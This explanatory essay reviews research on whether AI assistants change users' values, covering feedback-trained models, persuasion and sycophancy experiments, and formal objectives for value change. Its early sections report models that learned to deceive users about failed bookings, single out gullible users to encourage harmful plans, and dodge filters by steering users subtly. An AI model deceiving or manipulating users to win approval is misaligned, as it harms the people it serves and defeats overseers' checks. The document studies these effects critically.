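These arguments are about which policies score best, but training may never find those policies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested which policies training does find. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, to get a thumbs up from users. Other language models played the users, in conversations of one or two turns.

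The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In therapy-style chats, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, approved when the model supported them, and it learned to encourage them. In political chats, it learned to agree with users' views, even extreme ones. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

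Real users won't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did in the therapy chats. Even when the share was only 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main runs, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that cue.

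The remedies they tried worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking chats, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the therapy chats much safer.

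The experiment shows that a model can learn harmful ways of winning approval through ordinary training, and similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about changing values, because the simulated therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing and the model only learned to go along with it. The users deciding whether to try something for the first time are closer to the nurse, since they hadn't made up their minds. But the simulation made those users enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

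Later work has looked at other kinds of feedback. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences. The simulated users in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) lack the weaknesses that Williams and colleagues built into theirs. They offer brief praise or harmless style preferences, and they accept refusals without objection. The paper claims that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it progressively misaligned even when the training is benign. If this extends to feedback from such users, misalignment may not require gullible users. But misalignment covers more than influence on values.

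Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

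OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to resent, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It would not help Alice, because she stays satisfied.

### Incentive, behaviour and intention

Whether an AI has an incentive to influence people depends on its objective and setting, but having the incentive doesn't guarantee that it will learn to influence anyone. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, where more kinds of influence should become possible and worthwhile. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective.

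An AI can also influence people when its reward has nothing to do with their values. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for acting at random. They count this as an influence incentive if random actions happen to change what people want, because an agent that earns more reward will change people more. Other researchers reserve the term for cases where the agent gains from the change itself, and call the rest side effects.

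Intention is hard to establish. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied to therapy users. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. It rarely stated a harmful motive outright. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reaches its answers, so this reasoning doesn't prove that the model planned to manipulate people, even though it looks like such a plan. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed the excuses it learned to give users, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

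The nurse's assistant might therefore steer her towards the new job without intending anything. If influence were illegitimate only when someone meant to manipulate, the assistant's designers could build a system that reliably reshapes people's values, and its influence would still count as legitimate.

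## Do today's AI systems change what people value?

A week of conversations with an AI assistant could lead the nurse to believe something new about the job, rate careers as more important in a survey than she used to, or resign. It could also lead her to care less about her mother, which would be the clearest change in values and the hardest to measure. Experiments on simulated users can show what a model learns to do, but only studies of real people can show whether it works on them. Most of those studies measure beliefs, stated attitudes or intentions, and only a few measure anything close to values.

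### How much people change their minds without AI

People's moral judgements vary even when no AI is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their years on the waiting list, their number of child dependents and any past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

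When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly split.

Some people also seemed to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart matched slightly less closely. Many people came to rely more on whichever fact they already thought most important. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or working out a policy by going through cases, as the constructed view of values would predict. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from working out a policy and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they conclude that the two can't be told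 apart from choices alone.

If 15% of people changed their answer about a difficult pair of patients after discussing it with a chatbot, the chatbot might still have had no effect. A randomised comparison group solves most of this problem, because random wavering affects both groups and largely cancels out in the averages. The kidney study is only a rough baseline, because it covers hypothetical decisions over a fortnight and provides little evidence of how far people's convictions move in a year.

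### Handing moral judgement to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, has no comparison group. It used AI classifiers to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic.

The study counts a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's values, meaning the deep principles that guide them across many situations. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job who, after talking to Claude, starts to give more weight to titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment they actually value. A transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, so the classifiers rated the potential for distortion instead. For values, they rated how far the user handed moral judgements over to the AI.

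| Rating | What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI for value judgements, such as whether they are a good person | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI, for instance by trusting only its ethical guidance | about 1 in 2,100 |

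Together these make up about one conversation in 50. The study also rated the potential for distorted beliefs and distorted actions. At least one of the three kinds of potential distortion was moderate or severe in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In the moderate and severe cases involving values, Claude most often passed judgement on someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Anthropic therefore says that these users gave up their judgement voluntarily and were not passively manipulated. This evidence describes the conversations but doesn't show how much the verdicts changed anyone.

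Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. As they point out, some cases may have gone undetected. Their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and a user whose values had changed completely might not regret the change.

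Users had rated a separate set of over 500,000 conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted values got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs that value distortion had happened got a smaller share than average, but this is partly because the signs often included regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Still, the first result suggests that training on raw user ratings could reward an AI for taking over people's moral judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, on prompts designed to invite such behaviour. The model neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged the behaviour.

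The rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. On a test set, over 95% of the main classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" rating would count as agreeing with a "severe" one. Severe ratings are also so rare that a classifier could produce about the reported rate just by wrongly rating one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe.

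A more basic problem is that the definition of distortion assumes the user already has an authentic judgement for the AI to displace, and the nurse has none yet about her career and her mother. The classifier would flag her conversations if she kept asking Claude for verdicts. But an assistant that never gave an opinion, and changed her priorities only through its choice of questions, might well be rated "none". The study describes that level as an AI that helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.

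### Changing people's opinions

Randomised experiments can show that a conversation caused a change in someone's views. The largest are about political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

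People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

These are changes in stated attitudes, and many of them may have come from changes in belief. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, was less effective than this simple instruction. As with the Monetary Control Bill, people may have changed their opinion of a policy because they changed their minds about what it would do. However, the methods that made models more persuasive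 also made their factual claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. When open-source chatbots used it to pick from at least 12 candidate replies, they shifted people's views by a further 2.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. The chatbots in these experiments are old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in text conversations.

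AI can also change people's opinions without arguing. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated AI assistant moved towards the assistant's views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias.

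### Siding with the user

An AI that gives personal advice can change how people judge themselves by agreeing with them too readily, even if it has no position of its own to promote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

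In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, the people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, at 2.1 and 1.6 points for being in the right and 1.3 and 1.0 points for repair. In one of these, telling some people that a human had written the advice made no significant difference to either result. People trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

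The experiments compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, rather than with no conversation. The non-sycophantic model may have made people doubt themselves, so the difference between the two may overstate the effect of flattery alone. The experiments also measured judgements and intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show whether anyone later apologised or whether the effect lasted.

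The participants may have valued fairness and friendship as much as before but thought less about the other person. An exploratory analysis in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Leaving the other person out would work much like question order in a survey, by changing which considerations come to mind. An assistant that talked to the nurse only about her career could have a similar effect without flattering her.

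### Wanting more of the AI

Most of these experiments involved a single short conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of one language model, with tones ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

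At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk to four points. Yet people who used the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship was about six points higher, after adjusting for how they had felt at the start. A single conversation had no significant effect on that intention a month later. The month of warmer conversations did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

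This is the clearest evidence from these trials that an AI can change what people want, although they came to want more AI companionship, not a different way of living. It also gives some support to the worry about influence incentives. A company that trained a chatbot to maximise continued use could gain from making people want it more, even as they enjoyed it less.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation would put some people in this group anyway, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person ended up in the group for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. Having emotional conversations instead of political ones made about the same difference. With both a warmer version and emotional conversations, one more person ended up in the group for every 11.

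The evidence on behaviour is weaker. At the end of the study, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Overall, this share didn't differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions. People who had used the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had used it once, but Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned people to these two groups at random. The last measurements came as the month of conversations ended, so it isn't clear whether the wish for companionship would have faded afterwards.

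*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. But everyone used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering similar questions five days in a row. The trial mainly measured attitudes towards the AI and towards seeking advice, not people's wider values.

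### Moral judgements and real money

Teng and colleagues came closest to testing moral values directly. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For half of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. For the other half, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

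When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to this comparison. Average ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

The difficulty is that the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. (If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.) But people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them (regression to the mean). The average for the neutral conversations would hide this regression, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would tend to cancel out.

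Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing acts that had started with similarly high or low ratings. Right after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral group also fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two groups also narrowed, so some of the two-week change would probably have happened anyway.

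Even the immediate effect may have come partly from spending five minutes thinking about an act, since the comparison conversations were about something else. People also changed how they judged particular cases, which isn't the same as changing their general values. The chatbot was instructed to bring up considerations such as motives and pressure when arguing for leniency. Someone who then pictured a manager in a difficult position might rate the favouritism less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. The conversations had small and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

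In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision with real money after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. This evidence is useful because it measures behaviour and shows that people's ratings of an adviser were a poor guide to its effect. However, it covers only one kind of decision, and an average can hide opposite effects on different people.

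Other studies suggest that people act on AI advice, but selectively. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. They also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. If people respond to the quality of the reasons, they have some protection against crude influence, but less against an AI that is good at finding persuasive reasons for whatever it promotes.

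### What nobody has measured

No study has yet randomly assigned people to months of ordinary AI use or to none, and measured their general values before and after. Such a trial would be difficult to run, since many people already use AI and some would refuse to stop. It would also have to be large to detect a small shift. By a standard rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, so a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,400 people per group. Most of these experiments could not detect a shift that small, though it could matter if it affected a whole country.

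Nobody has tested the nurse's case either. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision and haven't settled what matters most to them, and randomly vary which question an assistant asks first. They could then record what people decide and what they care about a year later. Comparing the two groups would show how much control an assistant has over unsettled values, without assuming what anyone's true values are. Existing studies leave that question almost entirely unanswered.

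Both trials would miss influence that spreads from person to person. If most people in a country talk to the same few assistants, those in the comparison group will pick up some of the same ideas from friends, colleagues and the news. The measured difference between the groups could then shrink even as the total influence grew.

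## When values change, which version of the person should judge the result?

Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences an AI should serve when a person's earlier and later preferences conflict. In their example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then one day tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

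In their dynamic-reward model, each version of a person can score everything the AI does, including what it does while the person has other values. A policy is best for a version if it has the highest expected total score when that version scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every version of the person that the AI could bring about. Bob's situation is ambiguous because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it always to show them. The nurse is probably in a similar position, since the version of her who puts her career first and the version who puts her mother first would want different help.

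### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI. Seven add up scores and differ mainly in which version of the person gives them. The eighth, ParetoUD, gives every version a veto.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Appeal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the person scores each step with the values they hold at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
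| Final reward | The highest total when the person at the end scores every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The highest total when the person at the start scores every step | There seems to be nothing to gain from changing them | It can lock people in, or change them anyway |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total when each step gets its score from the versions likely to exist at that step without the AI | People can develop as they would have anyway | It gives up on helping them develop better than that, and can still change them |
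| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves the person's values developing exactly as they would without the AI | It rules out influence on values | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the next step alone, from the person as they are now | The AI has no reason to plan a change that pays off later | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, still wins |
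| Privileged reward | The highest total when one chosen version, real or ideal, scores every step | It works if the designers choose well | Someone has to choose, and the AI may still lead the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version finds at least as good as inaction, and that no other such policy beats for one version without being worse for another | No version ends up worse off than without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

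Developers can end up with one of these objectives without deliberately choosing it. People who rate chatbot replies usually judge a reply after reading it, so training on their ratings resembles final reward. It also resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a single step. Carroll and colleagues caution that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as everyone's values changing in the same way.

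### Serving the values a person started with

Initial reward means scoring everything by Alice's original values. Her assistant then can't raise its score by making her easier to please, but it may be able to raise it by stopping her from changing her mind.

Suppose the designers record Bob's values when he is already a believer. From then on, the AI loses points whenever it stops showing him conspiracy theories, even if his views change. If he recovers anyway, the AI's highest-scoring policy is to turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the AI keeps a person's values as they were when recorded. Recording Bob's values again later might not help, because if he is still a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

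Lock-in can also happen when nothing is wrong with the original values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot cooking together in a video game. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes them enjoy it more. Putting one onion in a pot would shift half of their enthusiasm to onions. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes therefore has a reason to stop them from handling onions, even when handling one would help them win.

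The term comes from a worry that advanced AI could stop the values of whole societies from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also shifts the focus from single users to populations, whose values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in conditions.

An AI can also serve someone's initial values by changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will dislike it. An AI that serves only his initial values will make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely, however unhappy he becomes. He then scores his life at −10 per step, or −500 after 50 steps.

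One could defend the AI, since the poet wanted to write even if it made him unhappy. People who give up on an ambition because it is hard sometimes wish that someone had held them to it. But this man is now suffering for an ambition he no longer has.

An AI optimizing real-time reward would leave the poet alone, because his later unhappiness would count against the plan, but it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. An AI optimizing natural shifts or myopic reward would protect the original Bob but push the poet into poetry. Unless the designers happen to choose the right version of each man to judge the result, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would leave both men alone, though the AI would then also not influence Diana to get off her couch.

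### Letting the later person decide

A person's later judgements can be better informed than their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if someone's moral preferences aren't well formed yet, an AI system should keep presenting them with cases and align with the preferences they eventually form. This is sensible if the cases only help people think. If the choice or order of cases also affects which preferences they form, the system has helped to produce the preferences it then follows.

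This problem is worst under final reward, which judges every step by the values the person ends up with. Over a single step, turning Bob into a believer scores +100, because his values as a believer determine the score, while leaving him alone scores +10. For the poet, the highest-scoring policy is to push him to write until the last step and then stop, presumably because his old ambition returns once the pressure ends and he then approves of everything that came before.

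Philosophers have found cases in which expecting to be glad of a choice is a poor reason to make it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a version of a case by Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that still seems a bad reason not to wait.

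### Giving every version a veto

ParetoUD avoids favouring any version of the person. A policy π passes its main test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every version θ that the AI could bring about.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score under policy π when version θ of the person scores every step, and π₀ is the no-action policy. The test permits influence as long as no version would rather the AI had done nothing. It never compares one version's scores with another's, so they don't need a common scale.

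Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows an AI to talk Taylor into either career. The nurse's case is similar. If every version of her thinks staying undecided is worst, ParetoUD allows her assistant to push her towards the new job or towards staying, and provides no reason to choose one over the other.

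In most of Carroll and colleagues' other examples, the vetoes rule out everything except inaction. The original Bob vetoes being shown conspiracy theories for even one step, and the tired Diana vetoes every nudge to exercise. Versions of a person who never come to exist also get a veto if the AI could have created them, so an AI with more ways of changing someone faces more possible vetoes of its help. For example, an AI that could turn people into conspiracy theorists would need those hypothetical conspiracy theorists to approve everything it did.

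The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. ParetoUD would presumably stop Alice's assistant from ordering the fast food, because her earlier self objects, and from blocking her delivery app, because her later self objects. The assistant could still decline to place the order, as she originally asked, but ParetoUD would allow this only because declining counts as doing nothing, and would give her instruction no special weight.

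Carroll and colleagues say that if inaction is the only option that passes their test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but harder to accept for an AI tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people in ways they may resist at first.

### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Parfit thought that a person's earlier and later selves could be almost like different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells his story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses those ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. If his older self asks her to forget them, she will be in much the same position as Alice's assistant.

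Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that the connection between earlier and later selves is a matter of degree, and that past commitments can bind less as it weakens. This seems plausible when people drift from their old ideals over decades. But it is a dangerous rule for an AI that can cause the weakening, because the more the AI changed Alice, the less her original instruction would bind it.

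Treating the older Russian as someone else also faces a general objection. The encyclopedia describes a view on which he is the same person in the ordinary sense but has a different "practical identity", meaning different core preferences and goals. On that view, his wife is still dealing with her husband and can't ignore his present wishes as though they came from a stranger.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. A childless person can't know what parenthood would be like for them, so they can't assign it the value that standard decision theory requires. Once they know, they may also want different things. Paul suggests treating such decisions as choices about whether to discover a new kind of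 life.

Paul's critics answer that people can know an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing authentically, by their own values.

If an AI built the mystery box, positive reports from people who looked inside are less reassuring, because looking might have changed them so that they love looking into boxes. Paul's suggestion doesn't protect people from this either, because Bob would also discover a new kind of life by becoming a conspiracy theorist.

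### Pettigrew's weighted average

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each possible life as a whole, and he argues that the person choosing now should use a weighted average of those values. Every self should normally get some weight, though one with morally abhorrent values may get none. People may give more weight to their present self and less to future selves who seem alien to them.

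His 2022 paper applies this to nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. He asks when a government may nudge someone into a decision that will change their values, and answers that the person's weighted average must favour the nudge both before and after it happens.

In one of his examples, a childless person values a childless life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. After adopting, they would value life as a parent at 128. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, becoming a parent scores

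(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38,

compared with 12 for staying childless. The average after adopting also favours the adoption, so the nudge is legitimate even though the person would currently prefer not to adopt.

In a second example, someone values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. After adopting, they would value these lives at only 12 and 8. They would still prefer being a parent, but would be far less satisfied with life. The weighted average for adopting is 99, which is below the 120 for staying childless, so Pettigrew rejects the nudge. ParetoUD would allow it, because every version of the person prefers being a parent. It can therefore be too permissive as well as too strict.

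Pettigrew gets the better answer here by comparing the scores of different selves. According to the encyclopedia, Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful, because it isn't clear that a score of 12 from a tired parent and a score of 120 from their childless self measure the same thing. She also objects that Pettigrew treats people's future selves like third parties. Pettigrew has proposed a way to put the scores on a common scale, but whether any such method works is still an open question.

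### When the AI chooses which self will exist

The weighted average has a further weakness when whoever does the nudging can also shape the future self. In the first adoption example, the future self's score for parenthood only has to exceed 24 for adopting to win. Suppose the choice is instead whether to spend every evening with a chatbot, and the person currently values that life at 8 and their present life at 12. If the chatbot can make them value it at 128, the nudge passes by the same arithmetic. Giving the present self 99% of the weight only raises the necessary score to just over 408. As long as the future self has any weight, an AI that can raise the future self's score enough can override the present self's preference.

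Pettigrew could reply that people may ignore future selves with abhorrent values. That might exclude the future selves of some conspiracy theorists, but being very fond of a chatbot isn't abhorrent. He could also give no weight to selves that result from manipulation, but then he would need a separate test for manipulation, and the weights were supposed to help decide which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues also worry about trusting the judgement of future selves who may have been unduly influenced. They add that even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans if people reset them at every decision.

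Pettigrew discusses people who, like the nurse, haven't yet decided how much weight to give their different selves. He would allow a nudge if there is strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour it, both before and after the nudge. If the nurse's decision depends on which question comes first, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen, and so no such evidence.

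He rejects nudges without that evidence because a government would be shaping its citizens' goals, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. This reason has little to do with weights. He also considers the objection that such nudges violate autonomy, but notes that on some accounts people are autonomous if they endorse their goals on reflection, and someone nudged into parenthood might do so. He says his objection to government nudges may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life, and a company whose assistant advises millions of people could plausibly be one. On this view, a friend might be free to ask the nurse a leading question that the company should not build into its product.

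### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so an AI that has only the scores and the rules for how they change must treat both people the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, every objective that uses only this information gets one of them wrong.

An obvious reply is that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different, and that designers should add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Needing to add these facts also suggests that the scores alone may not be enough to judge the change, since the facts may not be about how much each version of the person likes the result. Diana may have hired the trainer to push her on exactly this kind of evening,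 while Bob may have had no idea that the system was changing him, yet their scores could be identical.

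## Can an AI be trained to have no reason to change people's values?

If an AI had nothing to gain from influencing people, it would matter less which version of a person should judge its influence. Several researchers have tried to remove the incentive to influence people from training without first settling which values are best, and they have succeeded in theory and in small simulations. But an AI without that incentive can still change people, and it may advise them poorly because it has no stake in what they end up thinking.

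### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's reward, with arrows running from causes to effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed how to use such a graph to identify what an agent might gain from controlling. The method requires knowing what the agent's actions affect and what earns it reward, but not how the agent works inside.

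Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision may affect attendance, which affects the results:

lecture online → attendance → test results

Suppose the lecturer's best choice is to keep the lecture offline. Now imagine the lecture stays offline, but attendance is what it would have been online. If the test results would be different, the decision affects them partly through attendance, so the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive over attendance. Illness among the students affects attendance too, but the lecturer has no such incentive over illness, because the decision doesn't affect whether students get ill.

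This leads to a graphical test. In a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive over a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The 2019 version of the test didn't require the path to start at the decision, so it implied that a chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could make the opponent do so.

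If the nurse's assistant earns reward for her satisfaction, its diagram contains at least two paths:

- opening question → what the assistant learns about the job → quality of its advice → her satisfaction
- opening question → what she values → her satisfaction

The path through her values means the assistant could have an incentive to change them. It might not have one, since she might be equally satisfied whatever she came to value. But if designers can remove that path, they can rule out the incentive without having to find out how satisfied she would be under each set of values.

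### Cutting the path through values

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an AI's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs might be an example. Designers may be unable to rank the beliefs people could hold, or may think it wrong for a company to do so, but they can still refuse to reward the AI for moving people towards any particular belief.

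A path-specific objective does this by counting an action's effect on reward only along permitted causal routes. To score an action, the training procedure works out what reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, a is the action, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been under the default. This is the same kind of mixture as the offline lecture with online attendance.

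Suppose the assistant's opening question determines whether the nurse comes to put her career or her mother first, and that she will rate the assistant 8 in the first case and 5 in the second. Ordinary training favours opening with a question about her career. If the default is to open with one about her mother, both openings score 5 under a path-specific objective. The assistant then has no reason to prefer either, unless one would also help it give better advice.

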